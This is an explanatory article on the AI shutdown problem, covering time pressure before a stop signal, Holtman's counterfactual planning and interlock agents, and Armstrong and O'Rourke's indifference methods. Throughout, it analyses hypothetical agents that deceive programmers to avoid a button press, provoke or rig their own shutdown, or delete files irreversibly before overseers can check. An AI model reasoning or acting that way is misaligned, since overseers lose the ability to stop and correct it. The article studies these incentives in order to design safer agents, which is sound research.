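# Counterfactual planning for AI shutdown and the pressure to act before a stop signal

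## What is time pressure before a stop signal?

Time pressure before a stop signal is an incentive for an AI agent to act sooner than it otherwise would, because a stop may cut off reward it could still have earned. A stop signal is an input, such as a button press, that the agent's designers intend to make it stop acting. Time pressure is part of the shutdown problem, but most writing on that problem concerns agents that would resist a stop. An agent under time pressure can leave the button alone and stop as soon as someone presses it, but by then it may have finished what people would have wanted to stop. Two families of designs try to remove this pressure. In counterfactual planning, the agent chooses the action that would be best in a deliberately altered world model. Reward compensation compensates the agent for the reward it loses when it is stopped.

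The argument uses a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback. The agent receives this feedback, called the *reward*, at each time step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may face. The agent's *world model* gives the probability of each possible next event for a given situation and action. A policy's *expected reward* is the average of the total rewards along all the courses that events might take, weighted by their probabilities. The standard argument concerns an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected reward, an idealisation that real systems fit only loosely.

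### The shutdown problem

An agent that has been stopped earns no further reward. It loses its continuation value, which is the reward it could still expect from its present state if nobody stopped it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from this line. The agent doesn't need to fear death to have a reason to avoid shutdown, because staying switched on helps it achieve almost any goal.

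Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put the problem into a model with three moments: the agent acts, people press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent gets the utility that its programmers specified for normal work (utility plays the part of reward here). If somebody presses and the agent shuts down, it gets a fixed amount c. Now give the agent a way to make a press less likely, by deceiving the programmers, say. Let the trick cost χ in normal work and raise the chance of no press from p to p + δ. If normal work is worth v, the trick changes the agent's expected utility by

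δ(v − χ − c) − pχ

When c is low enough, the agent gains by deceiving people. When c is too high, it gains by getting the button pressed, and might even do harm on purpose so that somebody presses it. Setting c so that a press and no press are worth the same removes both incentives, but the balance is fragile. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) explains that, under the usual assumptions about preference, any improvement to the longer of two equally good "lives" makes the agent favor resisting shutdown, and any improvement to the shorter one makes it favor seeking shutdown.

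In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when people press a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent can meet all three conditions and still hurry. If anything, the third condition favours hurrying, because taking the reward early can be the competent choice when a stop may come.

### Ten now or fifteen later

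In an invented example with illustrative numbers, an agent has to clear old files off a company's servers. It can delete them at once, which nobody can undo, and receive a reward of 10. Or it can do the job carefully over five steps, which gives people time to check the list before anything is deleted, and receive a reward of 15 at the end. The agent does not discount future rewards. The stop hazard, h, is the probability that people stop the agent in a given step if they have not already stopped it, and it is the same for all five steps. If people stop the agent before it finishes the careful job, it gets nothing, whereas quick deletion earns the reward before they have their first chance to stop it.

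With no hazard, the agent waits, because 15 is more than 10. With a hazard of 10% per step, the agent has a 59% chance of lasting long enough to collect, so the careful version is worth 15 × 0.9^5 = 8.86. That is less than 10, so the agent deletes the files at once. The two options are equal when the hazard per step, h, satisfies 15(1 − h)^5 = 10, which gives h = 1 − (2/3)^(1/5), or about 7.8%.

| Stop hazard per step | Chance of lasting five steps | Worth of the careful version | What the agent does |
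| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 15.00 | waits |
| 2% | 90% | 13.56 | waits |
| 5% | 77% | 11.61 | waits |
| about 7.8% | 67% | 10.00 | either |
| 10% | 59% | 8.86 | hurries |
| 20% | 33% | 4.92 | hurries |

The break-even point depends heavily on how long the careful version takes. The agent would wait at any hazard below 33% if the careful version took one step, but a hazard of just over 2% would make it hurry if that version took twenty. A small chance of interruption is therefore most likely to displace work that is slow and checkable.

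Time pressure depends on the chance of a stop before the work is finished. If the agent knew that people would switch it off at step ten and not before, it would do the careful job and earn 15. If the shutdown were moved to step three, the careful job would be worthless.

### Four incentives

An agent that expects to be stopped may have reason to prevent or delay the stop, cause it, prepare for it, or rush to act before it. Each reason depends on different facts about the agent's situation and calls for a different remedy.

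If the hazard is 10% and the agent can disable the button, doing so makes the careful job worth 15 again. Its best alternative is the quick option at 10, so it would sacrifice up to 5 of reward to disable the button. Without the quick option, its alternative would be the careful job at 8.86, and it would sacrifice up to 6.14. The chance to hurry therefore makes this agent a little less inclined to resist. Delaying shutdown for five steps would work as well here as preventing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an odder route to delay. If people want the agent to shut down, but it has come to treat steps towards a goal as rewarding in themselves, it can gain by never shutting down and continuing to collect reward for approaching shutdown.

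An agent has an incentive to cause a stop when being stopped is worth more to it than carrying on. If the file-clearing agent received a reward of 20 for being stopped, it might delete something vital to provoke a stop. Some researchers would nonetheless build agents with shutdown as their goal, as a safeguard. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends this idea against the objection that such agents would manipulate people into stopping them.

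Preparing for a stop means arranging things so that it matters less. The file-clearing agent could start a second program to finish the careful job after its own stop. It has a reason to do this only if its objective counts files that something else clears after it has halted. Soares and colleagues make it a separate requirement of a safe design that the agent build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. Conitzer raises related cases even for an agent whose primary goal is to be off. Such an agent might postpone its shutdown and meanwhile make major changes in the world so that its plan cannot fail, or it might act quickly just before shutting down to help other AI systems in the same position. He grants that this last case may seem fanciful.

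Hurrying requires less than the other three. The agent only needs to believe that a stop is likely enough to make waiting the worse choice. It doesn't need any influence over the button. If δ = 0 in the formula above, nothing the agent does can change the odds of a press, so the gain from the trick becomes −pχ, a pure loss, and the agent leaves the button alone. But the comparison between 10 and 8.86 didn't depend on such influence. The agent took h as given, the way a farmer takes the chance of frost, and harvested early.

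Time pressure also requires that the agent keep what it earned before the stop. In the simplest version of the model by Soares and colleagues, pressing the button replaces the utility of normal work entirely, so an early gain counts for nothing if people later press it. If the odds of a press are fixed, an agent with that utility function has no reason to rush for early gains. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up reward step by step, so an early gain stays in the total.

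### A stop hazard acts like impatience

Many agents also discount, counting later reward for less even when it is certain. Let g be the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If the stop hazard is a constant h, the agent is still running after t steps with probability (1 − h)^t. Reward t steps ahead therefore gets the weight

g^t × (1 − h)^t = (g(1 − h))^t

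The hazard has the same effect in the formula as extra impatience. An agent with g = 0.9 and no hazard values the careful job at 8.86, just as the agent with g = 1 and a 10% hazard does.

Economists worked this out for human lifetimes long before anyone applied it to AI. The usual starting point is Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, recounts that economists have understood since that paper that the risk of death and the preference for earlier enjoyment affect a person's utility in the same way. In continuous time, the total discount rate is the rate of pure time preference plus the hazard rate at that moment. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* uses a model with discrete periods and no discounting beyond the survival probabilities, as in the file-clearing case. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and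 uncertain hazard rates*, gives the version closest to the formula, in which a risk-neutral recipient who faces a known, constant hazard should discount future reward exponentially.

The same equivalence holds in reinforcement learning. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) state in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that, for every policy, situation and action, discounting by a factor γ in a safe world gives the same value as not discounting in a world where the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. As that chance rises, γ falls towards zero and the agent becomes short-sighted.

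An observer who sees an agent take the quick 10 cannot tell from that choice whether the agent expects a stop or is merely impatient. Halevy makes this point about people, whose choices reveal only the combined effect of time preference and mortality risk. Modest discounting and a modest hazard can together make an agent hurry even when neither would alone. With g = 0.95 and no hazard, the careful job is worth 11.61, and it is worth the same with a 5% hazard and no discounting, so the agent waits in both cases. With both, the careful job is worth 8.98, so the agent takes the quick 10. Discounting at 0.95 lowers the break-even hazard from 7.8% to about 2.9%.

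All this assumes that the agent knows the hazard rate. If it is unsure, it should be somewhat more patient than an agent that is certain of the average. Sozou showed that if beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which falls off more slowly at long delays than an exponential does. With k = 0.1, the careful job is worth 15/1.5 = 10, compared with 9.10 if the hazard rate were known to be 0.1. It is worth more under uncertainty because the low-hazard possibilities, in which the agent very probably lasts the five steps, raise the average more than the high-hazard ones lower it.

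Fedus and colleagues tested this in Pathworld, a small simulated environment where an agent picks one path and follows it until it reaches the reward or dies. Path i gives a reward of i but takes i² steps, so a larger reward always means a longer exposure to risk. They trained agents with no hazard present and evaluated them with a new hazard drawn for each episode. The agent whose discounting matched the true distribution of hazards estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 or more for agents with a single fixed discount factor. The hazard in Pathworld is death in general, not people stopping a machine, but the agent faces the same kind of choice as one between ten now and fifteen later.

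### Obeying the signal after the damage is done

A stop signal is useful for correction because people can notice a mistake and step in before it becomes permanent. The careful version of the job gives them five steps in which to see that the list contains, for example, last year's payroll records, but the quick version deletes the files before they have a chance to notice. If somebody then presses the button, the agent halts at once because it has nothing left to earn by continuing (its continuation value is zero). A test that checks only whether an agent halts on command would pass this agent even though it had already deleted the payroll records.

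Closer supervision can make the time pressure worse. Suppose the company's staff grow uneasy and stop the agent more readily, raising the hazard from 5% to 10% a step. The agent switches from the careful version to the quick one, and the staff lose the time they wanted for checking. This happens only if the agent learns of the change and the hazard does not depend on its behavior. The agent would face a different problem if staff made it known that they stop hasty agents and leave careful ones alone.

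One response is to restrict what the agent can do. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, recommends gates and permissions that limit a system before any stop is needed. Its reason is that designers cannot guarantee from inside an agent that it will obey a stop. Time pressure is a second reason, and it would apply even if designers could guarantee obedience. If deletion required a person's approval, the quick option worth 10 would be unavailable, and the agent would do the careful job for 8.86. The drawback is that someone has to know beforehand which actions are irreversible.

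How far the argument applies also depends on what the agent values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the standard case for shutdown resistance that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that showing that staying switched on serves one of them does not show that it serves them all together. The same objection applies to hurrying. In the file-clearing case, at a hazard of 10%, the agent would prefer the careful version if it lost more than 1.14 in value, by its own measure, from acting before people could check. At 20%, the loss would have to exceed 5.08, about half the value of the quick deletion.

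## How does an agent plan as if its stop signal did nothing?

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman (2021) changes the model the agent plans with and leaves its goals alone. In the altered model, which Holtman calls the planning world, a stop signal never stops the agent. The agent works out which action is best in the planning world, then takes that action in the real world. The paper is about hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving, but the method suits any agent that plans with a world model.

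A counterfactual here is a model with some part of it replaced. In Holtman's example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. Changing every face of the red die to a 6 creates a counterfactual game. Its score beats the ordinary score with probability 5/6, because the green die adds the same number to both scores and an ordinary red die shows less than 6 five times in six. We can calculate this probability exactly even if no such die exists.

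### The learning world and the planning world

The learning world is where the agent acts and gathers observations. For a deployed agent, it is the real world. At each time step the agent's surroundings are in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and a new state s′ follows with probability S(s′, s, a). The agent doesn't know the function S. It keeps an observational record, a growing list whose entries each hold a state, the action the agent took there, and the state that came next. The list can start empty or with data from earlier training runs or a simulator.

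A learning system turns this record into a predictor, L, which is the agent's estimate of S. Holtman calls a learning system perfect if L eventually equals S, which can happen in toy worlds but generally not in complex ones. He calls it reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to S by a test that suits the application, such as a minimum score on a benchmark. This test doesn't involve reward. Agents are usually judged by how close they get to the highest possible reward, which conflates how well they predict with how well they earn reward. Holtman thinks this measure has led people to overlook designs like his.

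The agent builds a new planning world at every time step. This world starts in the agent's present state and moves from state to state as L predicts, while a reward function, R, scores each move. The agent looks for the policy, π_p*, that has the highest expected total reward in this world, with rewards discounted by a factor g per step. Finding the exact best policy is usually intractable, so a real system would use a reasonably good one.

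For the agent that clears old files off a company's servers, the state covers which files exist, how much of the list has been checked and whether somebody has pressed the stop button. L holds what the agent has learned about disks, backups and the habits of the staff. R gives 10 for deleting at once and 15 for finishing the careful job. Holtman calls an agent that carries out π_p* a factual planner, because its planning world is its best projection of what will really happen.

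### The safety-interlock agent

An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under certain conditions. To add interlocks, Holtman gives the learning world one more variable, the mode m, which is either "go" or "stop". With o for the observational record, the agent's policy becomes

π(o, s, m) = π_p*(s) if m = go

π(o, s, m) = Null if m = stop

Null is the action of doing nothing, and a more advanced design could run a prepared shutdown routine in its place. The mode changes from go to stop when any one of these conditions holds, and it never changes back:

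- somebody has pressed the stop button;
- the agent has run for more than T_max time steps;
- U_p, the expected total reward of the best plan in the planning world, exceeds a ceiling U_max.

The time limit is there in case the agent's overseers become unable to act, and the ceiling is there in case the agent's abilities grow too fast for anyone to reach the button in time. Holtman interprets U_p as a measure of the agent's power, whether it comes from intelligence, money or anything else that helps the agent reach its goals. If the ceiling were 12, the file-clearing agent would stop before doing anything, because its best plan is worth 15.

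None of these interlocks exists in the planning world, which has no mode, time limit or ceiling. The factual planner uses the same planning world, which is counterfactual here only because Holtman added a mode to the learning world and did not copy it into the planning world. The button is still there as a physical object, and L may predict quite accurately that someone will press it at eleven. In the planning world, the agent carries on working after that press.

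Leaving the mode out means engineers don't have to search the learned model L for the off switch. That search would be difficult because a large learned model might represent the idea "I get switched off" in several unconnected places, and a system that keeps learning could relearn the idea after somebody deleted it. Holtman would have programmers write the coarse structure of the planning world by hand, including the rule that the planned policy chooses the action at every step. The agent would learn only L, which is meant to describe its surroundings and not its control software.

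L must predict some things that the agent can never have observed. In the planning world, the agent can delete files after somebody has pressed the button, but the record contains no such case because the agent does nothing after a real press. Holtman's standard of reasonable learning covers every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record. He concludes that a learning system can't meet this standard from the record alone, but that adding a preference for simpler predictors will usually be enough, particularly if the agent has also tried some actions at random. Here the simple rule is that a delete command removes a file, whether or not anybody has pressed the button.

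### Why the stop schedule drops out of the plan

Holtman concludes only that the planning-world agent has no direct incentive to spend resources on preventing a button press, because it loses nothing when somebody presses the button. The real agent copies its actions. Holtman also lists indirect incentives that remain. The same construction also gives a result about the pressure to act before the button is pressed.

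Let V(s) be the most reward that the agent can expect in the planning world, starting from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = max over a of Σ L(s′, s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + g × V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The planned action in state s is one that reaches this maximum. The equation contains the state, L, R and g. It does not contain T_max or U_max, so changing either of them cannot change the planned action. An agent one step away from its time limit plans just as it would in the same state with a year to run.

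The button needs a longer argument, because L predicts when people will press it. Split the state into b, which records whether somebody has pressed the button, and x, which covers everything else. Suppose that R doesn't depend on b, and that in L a press has no effect on x. Then V depends only on x. The proof works backwards from the end of the plan. With no steps left, the value is zero in every state. If the value with n steps left depends only on x, so does the value with n + 1 steps left, because neither the next reward nor the odds of the next x depend on b. (A plan without an end, with g below 1, is the limit of these finite plans.) A higher chance of a press only moves probability between states that differ only in b, and those states have the same value. The agent therefore plans the same action, apart from ties, whether the chance of a press is 2% a step, 20% a step or 100% on the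 next step.

The difference from an ordinary planner is a single factor. Let W(k) be the worth of the careful job with k steps left, so that W(0) = 15, and leave out discounting. An agent that includes its own shutdown in its plans calculates

W(k) = (1 − h) × W(k − 1)

and at a hazard of 10% gets 8.86 for five steps. The interlock agent calculates

W(k) = W(k − 1)

and gets 15 for any number of steps and any hazard. It compares 15 with 10 and starts checking the list. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it doesn't abandon the check halfway through because a deadline is getting close. If its time limit leaves it a single step, the agent spends that step checking and then halts, with every file still on the servers. An ordinary planner in that position would have deleted them all.

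Whether the result holds in practice depends on the two assumptions about the button. It is plausible that the button's wiring affects nothing else, but less plausible that the people who press it don't, since they may react when a press does nothing. Some of Holtman's indirect incentives arise from these reactions. The result also covers only stops that work through the mode. If the staff stopped the agent by unplugging the servers, an accurate L would predict that files on an unplugged server cannot be cleared, and the agent would account for that loss when planning.

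### The haste that remains

While it is in go mode, the interlock agent takes the same action in each state as an otherwise identical agent that nobody can stop. The interlocks therefore don't make it hurry, but they also don't slow it down if it would have hurried without them.

Discounting can make the agent rush even when no stop appears in its plan. Holtman's plans have no fixed end, and for such plans the discount factor g generally has to be below 1, or the total reward may not be a definite number. The agent therefore usually values later rewards less. The careful job is worth 15g^5, which is less than the 10 for deleting the files at once if g is below about 0.922. Designers can set g closer to 1, but longer jobs require a higher g. If the careful job took a hundred steps, g would have to be above 0.996 for the agent to choose it.

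The agent also still plans around competition and deadlines in the task, because they are facts about its surroundings and a good L predicts them. Suppose that at each step there is a 10% chance that a rival program clears the files first and the agent gets nothing. The careful job is again worth 8.86, and the agent hurries. If the company is instead going to scrap the servers after three steps, the careful job is worth nothing. The agent therefore responds to a 10% hazard from a rival while ignoring the same hazard from the button. Most designers would want this, since an agent that overlooked real deadlines would be of little use.

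| Situation | Careful job, for a planner that models its own shutdown | What that planner does | Careful job, for the interlock agent | What the interlock agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody stops the agent | 15.00 | waits | 15.00 | waits |
| Stop hazard of 10% per step | 8.86 | hurries | 15.00 | waits |
| Stop hazard of 20% per step | 4.92 | hurries | 15.00 | waits |
| Certain stop after one step | 0 | hurries | 15.00 | waits |
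| No stop, discount factor 0.9 | 8.86 | hurries | 8.86 | hurries |
| No stop, rival with a 10% chance per step | 8.86 | hurries | 8.86 | hurries |
| No stop, servers scrapped after three steps | 0 | hurries | 0 | hurries |

The agent gets less real reward by waiting. At a stop hazard of 10%, the interlock agent earns 8.86 on average from a job it valued at 15, while deleting the files at once would have earned it 10. If a stop after one step is certain, it gives up the full 10. Waiting is a mistake in both cases as measured by R in the real world, but the designers chose it in exchange for time to look at the list.

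### A counterfactual planner that hurries

Before interlocks, Holtman introduces a simpler counterfactual planner, the short-horizon agent. It acts indefinitely in the learning world, but at each time step it builds a new planning world that ends after N steps. Holtman gives several reasons for wanting such an agent. It never invests in new capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off, so overseers can more easily foresee what it will do. Errors in R about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

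The short horizon can also create time pressure where there was none. Holtman took a real stop out of the interlock agent's planning world, but he gave the short-horizon agent's planning world an end that the real world doesn't have. If N is 4, that end comes before the careful job yields anything, so the agent compares 0 with 10 and deletes the files, even if nobody is ever going to stop it. An ordinary planner that expects a certain shutdown after four steps would make the same choice. If N is 5, the agent counts the 15 and waits.

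Counterfactual planning by itself therefore doesn't guarantee patience. It makes an agent plan with a chosen false assumption, and the effect on hurry depends on that assumption. One agent can also combine the two designs, and Holtman points out that his diagrams make it easy to see how. An interlock agent with a four-step horizon would ignore its stop button when planning and still delete the files at once. Its designers might have shortened the horizon to make the agent easier to oversee, but a short horizon excludes late costs as well as late gains. If deleting the payroll records brought a penalty of 20 at step six, a four-step plan would not count it.

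### Would a rational agent want its interlocks gone?

Many readers will suspect that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize that its stop signal works and plan accordingly. On this view, because the agent's goal is to maximize R and the interlocks hinder that in the long run, it would eventually aim to remove them. By the same reasoning, it would predict the stop and take the 10 while it could.

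Holtman calls this line of reasoning "somewhat compelling" but wrong, because it treats the agent in the planning world and the agent in the learning world as one agent. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function R, and no interlock stands in its way. If somebody insists on describing the learning-world agent as a maximizer too, Holtman supplies a reward function for it:

R^π(o, s, m, a) = 1 if a = π(o, s, m), and 0 otherwise

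This function gives the agent a point whenever it does what its policy prescribes. The file-clearing agent gets a point for each step of careful checking while its mode is go, and a point for each step of doing nothing once its mode is stop. Under this function, a stop doesn't lower the agent's score, so the agent has no reason to resist the stop or to hurry before it.

As Holtman himself notes, one can always define a reward for doing exactly what an agent does, so R^π is no evidence that the design is safe. Because such a reward always exists, knowing that an agent is rational isn't enough to predict its behavior. That requires looking at the calculation that selects its actions. In this design, that calculation is a search through the planning world, where preventing a stop doesn't by itself make damaging an interlock more valuable. A more intelligent agent would have a more accurate L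 and a better search, but neither would add the missing stop to its plan.

This reply holds only to the extent that the machine matches the design. Holtman considers an agent with an additional learning system that predicts the agent's own behavior, which is possible because every entry in the record shows what the agent did in a given state. None of his agents uses these predictions to build its planning world. If engineers did include them, the model would contain the pattern that the agent does nothing after a press, and the agent's plan would again account for the 10% hazard.

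Holtman classes all his agents as modified model-based reinforcement learners, which learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. Much reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the system learns which actions earn reward without building an explicit model. In theory one could train such a system on R^π, but Holtman warns that the training might take impractically long. He recommends adapting the model-free system directly instead, and considers this very straightforward for the interlocks.

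### A button in plain view

Holtman also presented the design in *Counterfactual Planning* (2021), a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One reader asked how it differed from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman replied that it would be hard to keep a reasonably curious agent from discovering the switch, and that safety would then depend on what the agent did with that knowledge.

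The two agents differ in whether the prospect of being switched off makes them hurry. Suppose the company hides the button from an ordinary planner, which therefore assumes a hazard of zero and starts on the careful job. During the first step it sees the staff switch off a similar program, and it now expects a hazard of 10% a step for itself. With four steps left, the careful job is worth 15 × 0.9^4 = 9.84. That is just under the 10 it expects from deleting everything without the check, so it does that instead. Under the assumptions of the proof, the interlock agent would keep its plan even if it saw the same event, read its own design documents and predicted to the minute when somebody would press its button.

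The idea of planning as if no stop would come is older than Holtman's paper. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) uses the heading "ignorance" for agents that behave as if an event such as shutdown were certain not to happen. That name can mislead, because the interlock agent knows about the stop signal and only plans as if it did nothing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) comes closer when it describes a related kind of agent, which chooses each action as if it will also be in control of all its later actions.

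Holtman later suggested, in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021), that a regulator could require powerful AI systems to use a "specifically incorrect world model", an option he considers promising but unfashionable. The file-clearing agent's model, for example, should be wrong about what a press does to the agent and as accurate as possible about everything else. If the model were inaccurate in general, the agent might wait its five steps and still not know which files held the payroll records.

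## Does it matter how the stop is taken out of the plan?

In the planning world of Holtman's interlock agent, people may press the button, but pressing it has no effect. Designers could instead remove the press from the plan. They could intervene in the model and set the button to "not pressed" whatever people do. Or they could have the agent condition on no press, so that it treats the absence of a press as a fact and adjusts its other beliefs to fit. If the stop hazard is the same whatever the agent does, the file-clearing agent waits under all three designs, because it compares 15 with 10 in each. The designs diverge when the agent's actions can change the odds of a press.

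### One graph, three operations

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. A working stop button gives a chain of five:

reason → decision → attempt → signal → response

The staff find a reason to stop the agent, such as payroll records on its list. They decide to stop it, somebody pushes the button, the button goes down and sends the signal, and the agent halts. The agent's actions influence the start of this chain because the staff react to them, and halting affects the agent's reward.

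An intervention fixes one variable at a chosen value, deletes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Fixing the signal at off is usually written do(signal = off), a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The staff in this model are as likely as before to find payroll records and push the button, but the button does not go down. Conditioning keeps all the arrows, but the agent discards every course of events in which the signal turns on and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Cutting the effect deletes the arrow from the signal to the response, which is equivalent to intervening on the response instead of the signal and setting it to "carry on".

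Holtman redraws the diagram by hand because he finds the do notation poorly suited to the complicated counterfactual worlds he needs, though the mathematics is the same. By his test, an agent has no reason to control a variable if no path of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through that variable to its reward. Intervening on the signal breaks this path before the signal. Cutting the signal's effect breaks it after the signal, though another path may remain through people's reactions to a button that no longer works. Conditioning on the signal leaves the whole path in place.

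Conditioning also changes what the agent believes about its own work. With invented numbers, suppose that the list contains an error with probability 40%, and that the staff press the button in 90% of cases with an error and 10% of cases without one. They then press 42% of the time, about as often as a hazard of 10% a step gives over five steps. Under an intervention, or with the effect cut, the agent still puts the chance of an error at 40%. If it conditions on no press, the chance becomes

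(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 6.9%

because a quiet button is evidence that nothing was wrong. Now let the agent add one more check, which costs 1 in reward and prevents a loss of 10 if the list contains an error, and assume that the staff judge only the original list. At 40% the check saves 4 on average, so the agent makes it. At 6.9% it saves 0.69, so the conditioning agent skips it and finishes sooner. No stop appears in its plan, but it still hurries a little, out of misplaced confidence.

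### What the agent expects people to do

Designers can break the chain at any link. The earlier they break it, the more false beliefs the agent has about people.

| Where the model departs from reality | What the agent expects people to do | How it treats signs of a coming stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between reason and decision | find the mistake and not think of stopping the agent | ignores complaints about its work |
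| Between decision and attempt | decide to stop the agent, then leave the button alone | also ignores an announcement that they will stop it |
| Between attempt and signal | push a button that does not go down | also ignores a hand moving towards the button |
| Between signal and response | push the button, see it go down, and watch the agent carry on | predicts the press and ignores only its consequence |
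| No cut; the agent conditions on no press | have no reason to press, or change their minds | takes each sign for a false alarm |

An agent whose model breaks the link between an attempt to press the button and the stop signal ignores a hand moving towards the button, but still switches off when it sees the button go down. Ignoring the hand prevents a last-minute rush. Suppose an ordinary planner has done two of its five steps when it sees the hand, and puts the chance of a stop in the next step at 95%. The rest of the careful job is now worth at most 15 × 0.05 = 0.75, while deleting everything immediately is worth 10, so it deletes everything. The agent with the altered model would see the same hand and keep checking.

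With a late break, the agent predicts people accurately until they press the button, but it then has to plan around people who have found that their button doesn't work. A break between their reason to press and their decision to press avoids this, because nobody in the plan tries the button. However, it also makes the agent expect its overseers to tolerate mistakes, which is a problem if its other plans depend on what they will tolerate.

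### Disbelief by way of reward

Designers can get the effect of conditioning without altering the agent's model. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe "effective disbelief", in which an agent behaves as if a given event could never happen. They compare two agents that bet on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other has accurate beliefs but gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because losing the bet doesn't change its reward.

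The general result concerns an event Z. Let y be the history so far, Y a complete history, and π the agent's policy. Let I(Y) be 1 if Z does not happen in Y and 0 if it does. An agent that disbelieves in Z values a policy at

V_¬Z(π, y) = [Σ R(Y) × I(Y) × P(Y | y, π)] / P(not Z | y)

where the sum runs over all complete histories. The numerator leaves out every history that contains Z, and the denominator rescales the rest. Now take an agent that believes in Z but receives the constant c in every history where Z happens, and the ordinary reward R in every other history. It values a policy at

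V(π, y) = c × P(Z | y) + P(not Z | y) × V_¬Z(π, y)

If no policy can change the probability of Z, then P(Z | y) and P(not Z | y) are the same for every policy. The second value is then the first multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the two agents rank all policies alike. Disbelieving in Z therefore leads to the same behavior as receiving a constant reward whenever Z happens, which is the paper's Theorem 13.

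For the file-clearing agent, let Z be a press within five steps and let c be 0. At a hazard of 10%, Z has a probability of 41%. Quick deletion is now worth 10 × 0.59 = 5.90 and the careful job is still worth 8.86, so the agent waits. If c were 20, both values would rise by 8.19, to 14.10 and 17.05, and the agent would still wait.

The agent stops hurrying here because a press at step four would cancel the reward of 10 for quick deletion. The reward therefore has to depend on the complete history, as it does in Armstrong and O'Rourke's definitions. A system that gives reward at each step would need some way to take the 10 back.

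### When hurrying makes people give up

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability, given any history, is the same for every policy the agent might follow. The agent may learn more about such an event, as people learn about tomorrow's weather, but it can't make the event more or less likely. Theorem 13 requires this property, which a press of the stop button often lacks.

Suppose that once the files are gone, the staff see no point in pressing the button. Quick deletion then reduces the chance of a press to zero, and with c = 0 it is worth the full 10. The careful job still faces the hazard and is worth 8.86, so the agent hurries. The agent would still hurry if the staff might press the button after quick deletion, as long as the five-step chance of a press was below 11.4%.

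Changing the constant doesn't solve this. The careful job is now worth 8.86 + 0.41c, which is more than quick deletion for any c above 2.79. But if the agent has other ways to influence the button, it again gains by preventing or causing a press unless c is exactly 15. The constant dropped out of the comparison only because the odds of Z were fixed.

The difficulty comes from the purpose of a stop button. People should press it more often when the agent behaves badly, so the agent's behavior ought to affect the odds of a press. If those odds were fixed, the button would satisfy the theorem but would be useless for correcting mistakes.

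If designers remove the stop signal's effect from the agent's plan, the agent gains nothing by persuading people not to send the signal, so it still compares 10 with 15 and waits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to replace a riggable event with an unriggable one. Their example is a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. Because it earns reward for serving people with wristbands, it gives one to everybody, which raises its expected reward per guest from about 0.50 to 0.99. They fix this by making the reward depend on whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards, since the robot can't influence that.

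For the file-clearing agent, the corresponding event is that people would have pressed stop within five steps if the agent had done the careful job. This event has a probability of 41% whatever the agent actually does. If the agent gets nothing when the event holds, quick deletion is again worth 5.90, even when it calms the staff, and the agent waits. However, someone has to estimate what people would have done, and as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the method doesn't let people control the agent through the real event.

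### The infinite improbability drive

An agent that conditions on no press, rather than receiving a constant reward when a press comes, also waits when hurrying would calm the staff, because given no press, quick deletion scores 10 and the careful job scores 15 however the staff feel. Conditioning on an event that the agent can influence leads to a stranger failure. Benja Fallenstein described it in 2014, and Armstrong and O'Rourke cite it in their warning about riggable events.

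Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses its stop button unless the ticket wins. When it evaluates this plan, it considers only the cases without a press, and in all of those it has won the lottery. It therefore behaves as if it could make arbitrarily unlikely things happen by arranging a press for every other outcome. Fallenstein called this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels.

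The objection also applies to a design that gives the agent, after a press, the utility it would expect given no press. The agent then expects that conditional amount whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own 2015 attempt at such a design. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent, but building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads. In a comment on a draft of another paper, Holtman insisted that this was a proven failure of the 2015 attempt, not just a worry, and credited Armstrong's 2017 work with a correct design.

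The same trick can make the agent hurry again. Suppose the file-clearing agent can run an untested bulk command that has a 1% chance of clearing both the old files and the backups, for a reward of 20. Otherwise, the command destroys the disk and the agent gets nothing, so the expected reward is 0.20. But if the agent also writes a script that presses the stop button when the command fails, and it conditions on the button not being pressed, it expects a reward of 20, because the command must then have succeeded. That is more than 15, so the agent runs the command at once.

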